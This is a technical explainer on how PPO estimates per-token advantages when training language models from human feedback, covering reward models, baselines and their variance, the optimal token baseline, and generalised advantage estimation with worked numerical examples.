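# Advantage estimation in PPO for training language models from human feedback

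## What does PPO optimise when the reward comes from human preferences?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high numerical rewards. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Two years later, researchers applied it to language models, with a reward derived from human judgements of the text. This was the start of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT.

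A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but people judge whole answers. For every token, PPO needs an estimate of how much better that choice was than what the model would have done on average. This estimate is called the advantage. It multiplies the token's update, so its sign determines whether the token becomes more or less likely, and its size determines how strong the update is. The advantage is hard to estimate because there is only one score for several hundred tokens.

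### From human comparisons to a score

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described the earliest version in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. Labellers saw four continuations and picked the best. After training with about 5,000 of these picks, people preferred the tuned model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. For summarisation, models trained with 60,000 picks mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some labellers judged accuracy quickly by checking whether the text was copied.

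A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) returned to summaries with larger models and much closer contact with the labellers. People preferred the summaries of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) moved from summaries to the prompts customers typed into OpenAI's interface. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

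The InstructGPT recipe, which became the standard one, has three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. In the second stage, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The third stage used PPO on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The fine-tuned model wrote an answer to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and PPO adjusted the fine-tuned model using the score.

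In the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give two reasons for collecting comparisons rather than more example answers. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate.

The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$ the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first is

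$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives an 88% chance. Training raises the probability that the formula assigns to the choices labellers made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score means little without another to compare it with. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero, and Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have mean zero and variance one.

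The scores are also a rough proxy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained on some of the labellers predicted those people's choices 72.4% of the time and the choices of the rest 69.6% of the time. A policy (the usual name for the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over the next token) can drift into text that the reward model overrates. To hold it back, all three projects subtracted a KL penalty, a cost for assigning probabilities that differ from those of a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The full reward for an answer $y$ is

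$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the whole answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. PPO tries to maximise the average of $R$ over the prompts and the policy's own answers. That is some way from maximising human preference, and further still from human values in general: Ouyang and colleagues describe their model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

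### One answer as a chain of decisions

*From r to Q* (2024) describes text generation using reinforcement learning's terms of states, actions and rewards. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Appending that token to the current state gives the next state, and the episode ends when the policy emits a special end token. The current state and action fully determine the next state, so once the prompt is fixed, the only randomness comes from the policy's sampling.

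*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives a per-token reward formula in which every token receives its own share of the KL penalty, but only the last token also receives the reward model's score. In a 300-token answer, the part of the reward that comes from human preferences is therefore added only at token 300.

Some descriptions treat the whole answer as a single action with a single reward, called a bandit problem. Ouyang and colleagues use that word for their set-up, but they also apply the KL penalty to each token and train a network to predict values, which both belong to the token-level view. This mixture is common, and it also explains why RLHF does not use discounting, the usual practice of giving later rewards less weight. Lambert observes that the score applies to the whole answer, so there is no justification for shrinking its effect on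 the early tokens.

Three definitions follow. The return is the sum of rewards from a given token to the end of the answer:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

The value of a partial answer is the return to expect if the current policy completes it, $V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t]$. The advantage of a token is the expected return after choosing it, minus the value before the choice. Since the next state is certain, this comes to

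$$A(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

that is, the token's own reward plus the change in value it brings about.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the policy has written "The capital is". It continues with "Canberra" with probability 0.6 or "Sydney" with probability 0.4, and then stops. The reward model scores the first answer 3 and the second −2, and there is no KL penalty. The value of "The capital is" is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−2) = 1, so "Canberra" has an advantage of 3 − 1 = +2 and "Sydney" has an advantage of −2 − 1 = −3. Their probability-weighted average is zero, as it always is for exact advantages. If every other way of opening the sentence would have led to the same odds of each answer, "The" also has an advantage of zero, even in the answer that scored 3.

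### The policy gradient, and two ways to get it wrong

To use these numbers, PPO needs to know which change in the model's parameters $\theta$ raises the average reward $J(\theta)$. Each possible answer contributes its probability times its reward, so the question comes down to how the probabilities change. Calculus supplies the identity $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, which turns the gradient back into an average that sampling can estimate. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its logarithm is therefore a sum over tokens:

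$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big].$$

This is the policy gradient. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes token $a_t$ more likely, and $R$ sets how far to move in that direction. Every token of the answer gets the same weight here, so "The", "capital", "is" and "Canberra" all get 3. Replacing $R$ with each token's own advantage leaves the expected gradient unchanged and removes much of the noise. PPO builds on that version.

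The true advantages are unknown, so training has to use estimates, which can be wrong in two ways. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams heavy has a bias, or systematic error, while one whose readings scatter around the true weight has variance. Weighing the flour a hundred times and taking the average reduces the effect of the scatter but doesn't remove the 50-gram error.

The same applies to the value of "The capital is". If the policy finishes the sentence once, the return is either 3 or −2, while the true value is 1. This estimate is unbiased, because the returns average 1 over many completions, but its standard deviation is about 2.4. Averaging a hundred completions reduces that to about 0.24 but takes a hundred times as much computation. A trained network can instead predict the value directly. If it always outputs 1.4, its estimate has no variance but has an error of 0.4 that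 repetition won't remove.

### The clipped objective

Sampling answers from a large model is slow, so it pays to take more than one gradient step on each batch. Ziegler and colleagues took four; Lambert gives one to four as common practice. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO keeps track of the gap with a ratio for each token,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

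the token's probability now, divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. Multiplying the advantage by this ratio corrects for the drift, but Schulman and colleagues warn that repeated steps with no limit on them can change the policy destructively. Their remedy is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big],$$

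where "clip" forces the ratio into the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. With their suggested $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that is 0.8 to 1.2.

"Canberra" has an advantage of +2 and an old probability of 0.6. If a few steps raise its probability to 0.9, the ratio is 1.5. The unclipped term is then 1.5 × 2 = 3.0, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is 2.4, and it stays there if the probability rises further. The gradient for this token is therefore zero once its probability exceeds 0.72, the point at which the ratio reaches 1.2.

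"Sydney" has an advantage of −3 and an old probability of 0.4. Suppose its probability has dropped to 0.1, which gives a ratio of 0.25. The unclipped term is 0.25 × (−3) = −0.75 and the clipped term is 0.8 × (−3) = −2.4. The minimum is −2.4, which is again flat, and the downward push ended when the probability reached 0.32. If the probability had instead risen to 0.6, the terms would be −4.5 and −3.6. The minimum would be the unclipped −4.5, which still responds to the ratio, so the objective would push the probability back down. The clip removes the gradient only when the probability has already moved far enough in the right direction.

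"Right" here means right according to the estimated advantage. If the estimate has the wrong sign, clipping limits the size of the mistake but doesn't reverse it. The limit isn't strict, because all tokens share the same parameters and updates for other tokens can push a probability past it. On the first step after sampling, every ratio equals 1, so the clip has no effect and PPO is an ordinary policy gradient weighted by the estimated advantages.

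The original evidence for clipping comes from simulated robotics. Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven tasks, with three runs on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best variant with a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, mainly because one task went very badly. The policies were tiny networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so these results are weak evidence about billion-parameter language models. Ziegler and colleagues do not seem to have retuned much, as they kept the defaults for all but a handful of settings, such as batch size and learning rate.

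### Four models in memory

A PPO run with a reward model keeps four networks loaded, usually all of them language models.

| Model | What it takes in | What it puts out | Does PPO change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Prompt and partial answer | Probabilities for the next token | Yes |
| Reference model | Prompt and partial answer | Probabilities for the next token, for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Prompt and complete answer | One score | No |
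| Critic | Prompt and partial answer | Predicted return from this point | Yes |

The old policy in the ratio needs no fifth network, because the program only has to store the probabilities of the tokens it sampled.

The reward model and the critic are easy to confuse, especially because Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both started the critic as a copy of the reward model. The reward model rates finished answers and is trained on human comparisons before PPO begins. The critic, also called the value model, predicts how much more reward an unfinished answer will earn if the current policy completes it. It learns from the policy's own returns during the run, and the correct predictions change as the policy improves. PPO uses these predictions to compute advantages, usually through generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a weighted sum of the critic's step-by-step errors.

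Keeping a policy, reward model and critic in memory takes a lot of space. In their summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues made all three the same size. They gave the critic its own parameters because, in a shared network, its updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models, even for the 175-billion-parameter policy. This saved computing power, and they had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for a critic.

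### Reward models and verifiable rewards in late 2026

The score at the end of an answer can come from a program instead of a reward model if the program can check the result, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running tests on code. This kind of score is called a verifiable reward. The Tülu 3 project at the Allen Institute for AI, in which Lambert took part, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in autumn 2024.

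*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends making tasks verifiable by a program whenever possible, because the program gives the same score every time, takes very little compute, requires no extra model, and is harder for the policy to exploit than a learned approximation. The guide also notes that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be verified this way. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a middle option, rubrics, in which a language model judges an answer against several written criteria and a formula combines the verdicts into one score. Rubrics can score tasks that no program can check, but the scores then depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

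Research attention has moved towards verifiable rewards. Lambert now treats preference training as one part of a longer process, used mainly for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and sees most current innovation in verifiable rewards and reasoning. Training recipes often combine preference training with verifiable rewards. Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through large-scale training on verifiable problems, then a final stage that combined such problems with preference reward models. PPO with a reward model and a critic is the best-established form of RLHF, but it is now one option among several. In the preference stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO) can replace PPO. It adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Training on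 checkable answers often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares several answers to the same prompt.

The algebra of returns, values and advantages is the same whatever the source of the score, but experimental results from one source may not hold for another. A check on a final answer typically returns 0 or 1 and is nearly always right. A reward model returns a graded number with an arbitrary zero, and it becomes less reliable as the policy's output moves away from the reward model's training text. A more accurate advantage estimate makes PPO better at raising whatever score it receives. This should produce more correct answers when the score comes from checking mathematics, but with a reward model it may also lead the policy to exploit the model's mistakes sooner.

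## Why subtract a baseline from the reward?

Training subtracts a baseline from the return and uses the difference to scale a token's update. A well-chosen baseline removes much of the variance in the gradient estimate. Any baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged if it does not depend on which token the policy picked. PPO normally uses the value as the baseline, and the return minus the value is a one-sample estimate of the advantage.

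### Two answers that score 10 and 11

Suppose a policy gives one of two answers to a prompt, each with probability 0.5, and the reward model scores the first 10 and the second 11. The policy has a logit for each answer, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. The derivative of the sampled answer's log-probability with respect to the first answer's logit is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 if the policy samples the first answer and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 if it samples the second. The gradient estimate is this derivative times the score, or times the score minus the baseline if one is used.

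| | First answer sampled | Second answer sampled | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 11 × (−0.5) = −5.5 | −0.25 | 27.56 |
| Baseline of 10.5 | −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 | 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The mean is negative in both rows, so on average training correctly lowers the probability of the worse answer. Without a baseline, each estimate is large and mostly reflects which answer the policy sampled. The standard deviation is 5.25, which is 21 times the mean's magnitude, so it would take 441 samples to bring the standard error down to that magnitude, whereas with the baseline one sample gives the exact gradient.

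For any baseline $b$, the variance in this example is $(10.5-b)^2/4$. If the scores were 110 and 111, the variance without a baseline would be about 3,053, even though the answers would be just as easy to tell apart. The noise in an update with no baseline therefore depends partly on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary.

### Why the average gradient stays the same

Take a fixed state $s$ and any number $b(s)$ that does not depend on the action. The baseline's contribution to the expected gradient is

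$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[b(s)\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\sum_a \nabla\pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The middle step uses the identity $\pi\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$. The next step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 for any parameters, so their sum has zero gradient. Raising one token's probability must lower others, so an equal reward for every token cancels out.

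Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient estimate for a family of algorithms he named REINFORCE, as long as the baseline is independent of the output given the network's weights and input. The same argument lets PPO ignore rewards that arrived before a token. At token 200, the KL penalties for the first 199 tokens are already fixed, so they act as a baseline, and dropping them turns the total reward into the return $G_t$.

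The proof fails if the baseline depends on the action, because $b(s,a)$ must then stay inside the sum, and $\sum_a b(s,a)\nabla\pi(a\mid s)$ is generally not zero. Training then follows the gradient of $R-b$ instead of $R$. In the two-answer example, suppose the baseline is 9 for the first answer and 11 for the second. The remainders are 1 and 0, and the average gradient for the first logit is +0.25, so training favours the worse answer. If the baseline is always the sampled answer's own score, every remainder is zero, which removes the variance but also prevents any learning.

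In practice, the baseline is often the average score of $K$ answers to the same prompt, including the answer being evaluated. This biases the gradient estimate by multiplying its expected value by $1-1/K$, which leaves its direction unchanged. Lambert points out that leaving the answer's own score out of the average removes the bias.

For a token in the middle of an answer, the baseline may use the prompt and all earlier tokens. It may not use the token itself or later ones, since those depend on it. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) also gives the critic a reference solution that the policy cannot see. Such outside information adds no bias to the baseline if it is independent of the current token, given the text so far.

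### Noise can change where training ends

An unbiased gradient estimate is correct only on average, and training takes a limited number of noisy steps. Williams wrote that his theorem gave no grounds for preferring one baseline to another, but in simulations, baselines that tracked recent rewards made learning much faster and sometimes changed the outcome.

One of his cases was a unit that outputs a random number from a bell curve and learns both the curve's centre and its width. When rewards were never negative and there was no baseline, the width could shrink to zero before the centre reached a local maximum of the reward function. Every sample earned some reward, and most samples fell near the centre, so training kept narrowing the search around the current centre.

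A language model trained with only positive scores runs a similar risk. Training pushes up the probability of every answer the model samples, including the bad ones, and bad answers become less likely only when other answers get larger pushes. Over enough samples the better answers should win, but by then the policy may have stopped producing some of them. Williams's results show that this can happen, but he worked with very small networks, so we can't tell from them how often it happens in RLHF.

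### The baseline with the least variance

Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which baseline is best. The derivation is short if the whole answer counts as one action. Write $g=(R-b)\nabla\log\pi$ for the gradient estimate. Its total variance is $\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2-\|\mathbb{E}g\|^2$, and the second term does not depend on $b$. The first is

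$$\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2=\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2R^2\big]-2b\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2R\big]+b^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2\big].$$

This is a parabola in $b$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the minimum:

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2\big]}.$$

Any other constant baseline adds variance of $\mathbb{E}[\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2]\,(b-b^*)^2$, so the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the optimum.

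The value is the plain average of the rewards, while the optimal baseline gives more weight to answers with large gradients, because errors in the factors multiplying those gradients distort the update more. Unlikely answers tend to have large gradients, since there is more room to raise their probability. With only two possible actions, the optimal baseline weights each action's reward by the other action's probability, a result that Greensmith and colleagues trace to Dayan in 1990.

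In the example of Australia's capital ("Canberra" with probability 0.6 and score 3, "Sydney" with 0.4 and −2), the value is 1, but the optimal baseline is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate for Canberra's logit is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 if the model samples "Canberra" and −2 × (−0.6) = 1.2 if it samples "Sydney", so its variance is zero. Subtracting the value, the standard baseline, is slightly worse here because the estimate becomes 0.8 or 1.8, with a variance of 0.24.

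That happens only because the optimal baseline here is zero. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the preferences unchanged but raises the variance without a baseline to 24. With the value as baseline, the variance is still 0.24, because the value rises with the scores and stays near the optimum.

The two baselines are equal when the squared gradient norm is uncorrelated with the reward, and Greensmith and colleagues call the average a good choice when the two are nearly independent. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) omits this condition and calls the value the variance-minimising choice, which is not true in general. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the value baseline by assuming independence and describes its variance as almost the lowest possible. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using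 Optimal Baselines* (2022) calls the value baseline a heuristic "with seemingly little formal justification", but accepts that PPO's success shows it is useful. For language models, *KL for a KL* (2026) derives the weighted formula for a single token but uses the value as its baseline.

This seems a reasonable choice when the alternative is no baseline, judging by the gap between 0.24 and 24. Experiments are needed to tell whether the remaining gap matters over thousands of tokens.

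### Why reward models need a baseline for each prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so an offset $c(x)$ added to every score for prompt $x$ cancels, even if it differs between prompts. A reward model that scores answers to a cooking question around 10 and answers to a legal question around −3 fits the comparisons as well as one that scores both around zero. The comparisons don't determine these levels, which depend on the network's starting weights and how it generalises.

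Ouyang et al. and Ziegler et al. each re-centred their scores with a single correction for all prompts, which cannot remove offsets that vary between prompts.

The offsets add noise to the gradient estimate but do not bias it, because $c(x)$ does not depend on the answer and the proof for baselines therefore applies to it. Suppose the two cooking answers score 10 and 11 and the two legal answers −3 and −2, all equally likely for their prompt. With the overall average of 4 as the baseline, both cooking answers get positive weights (6 and 7) and both legal answers get negative weights (−7 and −6). An update based on one answer per prompt could therefore reinforce the worse cooking answer and suppress the better legal answer. The gradient estimate for each prompt's logit has a variance of 10.56 with this shared baseline, and zero with separate baselines of 10.5 for cooking and −2.5 for legal.

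This problem is milder with verifiable rewards. Their absolute values are meaningful, and although the average reward can differ between prompts because some problems are harder, the averages can differ by at most 1 when each reward is 0 or 1. Training a reward model on comparisons doesn't limit its offsets in this way.

### From one constant to a baseline for every token

Baselines differ in how much of the variation in returns they can predict.

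| Baseline | How to obtain it | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Average some scores before training | The shared zero point | Changes during training and differences between prompts |
| Moving average | Update an average with each new batch | The zero point and most of the change during training | Differences between prompts |
| Per prompt | Estimate the expected score for this prompt | The prompt's offset and difficulty as well | The effects of earlier tokens in the same answer |
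| Per token | Estimate the expected return from this partial answer | The effects of earlier tokens as well | The luck of the tokens still to come |

A constant becomes outdated as the policy improves. If scores rise from about 0 to about 5 while the baseline stays at 0, most answers end up with positive weights again. Williams describes a moving average that avoids this:

$$\bar r_t=\gamma r_{t-1}+(1-\gamma)\bar r_{t-1}.$$

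Here $t$ counts training steps and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the average follows new rewards. The average uses only past rewards, so it is independent of the current answer. But it still combines rewards from all prompts, so in the cooking and legal example it would settle near 4 and do no better than the constant.

A per-prompt baseline solves that problem, but it subtracts the same value at every token of an answer. Suppose an answer is equally likely to open with a sound sentence, which leads to an average score of 10, or a false one, which leads to an average of 0. The closing sentence then adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The average for the prompt is 5, so after a sound opening, the good closing gets a weight of 11 − 5 = 6 and the bad one gets 9 − 5 = 4. Both weights are positive, so either closing is reinforced when it is sampled. A per-token baseline would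 be 10 by then, giving weights of +1 and −1. The average gradient for the logit of the good closing is 0.5 with either baseline, but the per-token baseline reduces the variance from 6.25 to zero.

These figures assume the expected scores are known. In practice, a per-prompt baseline usually comes from the scores of several sampled answers, and a per-token baseline usually comes from a critic. The critic's prediction before the first token also serves as a per-prompt baseline.

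### The optimal token baseline

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, tried to bring the variance-minimising weights to language models without a critic. Their baseline for token position $t$ is

$$B_t^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}[G_tW_t]}{\mathbb{E}[W_t]},\qquad W_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\|\nabla\log\pi(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})\|^2.$$

The weight $W_t$ adds up the squared gradient norms of all tokens so far. Computing these norms exactly would take a separate backward pass through the model for every token, so Li and colleagues use the gradient with respect to the logits instead:

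$$\hat w_t=1-2\pi(y_t)+\sum_v\pi(v)^2.$$

This needs only the probabilities that the model has already computed. With two possible tokens, it equals 0.5 when both have probability 0.5. When the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.0002 for the likely token and 1.96 for the unlikely one. Tokens that the model predicts confidently therefore add almost nothing to the weight, while surprising tokens add a lot.

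The program samples a group of answers to the same prompt. At each position, the baseline is the average of their returns, weighted by each answer's accumulated weight. Suppose one answer scores 1 and another scores 0, and their accumulated weights at token 100 are 30 and 10. The baseline there is 0.75, so the advantages are +0.25 and −0.75. If the weights are equal by token 600, the baseline is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The baseline changes with position but is the same for every answer in the group, whereas the value depends on what each answer contains so far.

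Li and colleagues' baseline is optimal only under strong assumptions. The exact optimum involves products between the gradients of different tokens, so computing it would require storing a vector as long as the model's parameter list for every token. Li and colleagues replace these products with accumulated squared norms, assuming that gradients within an answer point in similar directions. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the unbiasedness proof. A token's gradient averages zero given the earlier text, so its product with any earlier token's gradient also averages zero over the policy's own answers. If the gradients usually pointed in similar directions, these products would usually be positive and their average would be above zero.

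They also assume that future gradient norms are about equal across answers to a prompt. Their derivation then gives a mixture of the weighted and plain averages, of which they keep only the weighted part. Each answer's own score also enters its baseline. Li and colleagues treat the resulting bias as negligible, but it may not be with four answers per prompt. An answer with a large weight pulls the baseline further towards its own score, so the gradient does not shrink by the same factor for every answer.

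The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments, all on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base to solve problems in a single reply and Qwen2.5-7B to solve them by writing and running Python code in up to five turns. They sampled 16 answers per prompt, each up to 8,192 tokens long. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

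| Method | Single reply, 2025 | Single reply, 2024 | With Python, 2025 | With Python, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.31 | 31.35 | 18.54 | 27.60 |
| Leave-one-out average | 24.38 | 28.96 | 20.10 | 25.00 |
| Weighted by answer length (OPO) | 27.29 | 35.31 | 20.83 | 29.90 |
| Weighted by gradient, per prompt | 30.10 | 33.13 | 21.15 | 30.63 |
| SimpleTIR, which filters out invalid runs | – | – | 26.67 | 37.91 |
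| Optimal token baseline | 30.31 | 37.29 | 28.13 | 41.46 |

The token baseline came first in every column, with its largest lead over GRPO in the Python runs. Some margins are tiny, such as its lead of two correct answers out of 960 over the per-prompt version in the first column. The table has no error bars, and it gives each method's best score during training, which favours methods that keep training for longer. The main difference between the methods was that the token baseline's runs stayed stable, while the others' eventually collapsed, with a sudden surge in the size of the gradient followed by a fall in scores. The token baseline also performed about as well with four answers per prompt as with 32, and using four cut the number of generated tokens by 66% for single replies and 68% with Python.

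Further comparisons suggest that the choice of weights matters. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025), which introduced OPO, derives the optimal baseline for each prompt, and OPO approximates the squared gradient norm by the answer's length. But Li and colleagues found that longer answers within a group tended to have smaller accumulated norms, and training collapsed early when they used length for the weights in their own method. Using the current token's norm alone also worked less well than using the accumulated sum. They interpret this result as support for their assumption about gradient directions, but it shows only that the accumulated weights worked better in these runs.

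With a reward model, the formula would still cancel a prompt's offset, because adding 10 to every score also adds 10 to the weighted average. The gain in stability is less certain to carry over. Li and colleagues used neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, and their answers could be far longer than the few hundred tokens typical of preference training. Longer answers let more noise build up. They also did not compare their method with PPO with a trained critic.

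## How does one score become an advantage for every token?

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) combines the rewards in an answer with the critic's prediction at each token. Because the score arrives only with the last token, an earlier token can get credit either from the score itself or from a rise in the critic's prediction before the score arrives. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two.

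Schulman, Moritz and colleagues named the method and gave it its standard analysis in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), two years before PPO. They worked with simulated robots, and they credit the formula itself to papers from 1998 and 2009.

### From k-step estimates to a sum of TD errors

Let $\hat V(s_t)$ be the critic's prediction just before token $t$, in an answer of $T$ tokens. No reward can follow the last token, so $\hat V(s_{T+1})=0$. The simplest estimate of a token's advantage takes the definition of the advantage and puts predictions in place of the true values:

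$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

This is the temporal-difference error, or TD error. Using a prediction in place of rewards that have not arrived yet is known as bootstrapping.

For every token except the last, this estimate depends heavily on the critic. An alternative is to wait for $k$ tokens before bootstrapping:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + \hat V(s_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t) = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\delta_{t+l}.$$

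The second equality holds because each prediction in between is added once and subtracted once when $k$ successive TD errors are summed, so these predictions cancel. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a small $k$ makes the estimate depend on the critic's accuracy, while a large $k$ adds more noise from the rewards. With a single score at the end, that noise comes mostly from which tokens the policy happens to sample later.

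GAE takes a weighted average of the estimates for all $k$ instead of choosing one. Let $D=T-t+1$ be the number of tokens from $t$ to the end. In Wei and colleagues' version for finite answers, the $k$-step estimate gets weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$ for every $k$ below $D$. The estimate with $k=D$, which runs to the actual score, gets the remaining weight, $\lambda^{D-1}$. Stopping after each token with probability $1-\lambda$ and using the prediction there would give the same weights. For λ = 0.95, the stop in a long answer would come after 20 tokens on average.

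The average simplifies. The TD error $\delta_{t+l}$ is part of every estimate with $k>l$, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. Therefore

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

With λ = 0, only the token's own TD error remains in the sum. With λ = 1, the sum equals $G_t-\hat V(s_t)$, the return minus the critic's value estimate, so the critic serves only as a baseline.

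The original formula also has a discount γ, which multiplies the next prediction in each TD error and turns $\lambda^l$ into $(\gamma\lambda)^l$. Language models are usually trained without discounting, so γ is 1. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives a further reason for this choice: a lower value would penalise long answers relative to short ones. With γ = 0.99, a final score of 1 would be worth 0.61 at the first token of a 50-token answer and 0.0066 at the first token of a 500-token answer.

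Both parameters shrink distant terms, but Schulman and colleagues point out that λ below 1 biases the gradient only if the critic is inaccurate. Setting γ below 1 biases it even with a perfect critic, because this changes the quantity that training estimates. Lambert thinks discounting may become relevant again for agents, whose tool calls and web searches are separate decisions with their own long-term consequences.

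### Four tokens and a score of 1

Suppose a four-token answer scores 1, with no KL penalty, and the critic's predictions before the four tokens are 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. The first TD error is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the last is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

| Token | Prediction before it | TD error | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.723 | 0.1 |
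| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.656 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.375 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Taking the weighted average of the $k$-step estimates gives the same numbers. For the first token, the one-step to four-step estimates are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. At λ = 0.95, their weights are 0.05, 0.0475, 0.0451 and 0.8574, so the weighted average is 0.723.

The sign of the third token's advantage depends on λ. The critic's prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.5 when the policy writes this token, so with λ = 0 the advantage is −0.1 and PPO makes the token less likely. With λ = 1 the advantage is 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, because the answer scored higher than the critic predicted at that point, and PPO makes the token more likely. In general the advantage is −0.1 + 0.5λ, so it changes sign at λ = 0.2.

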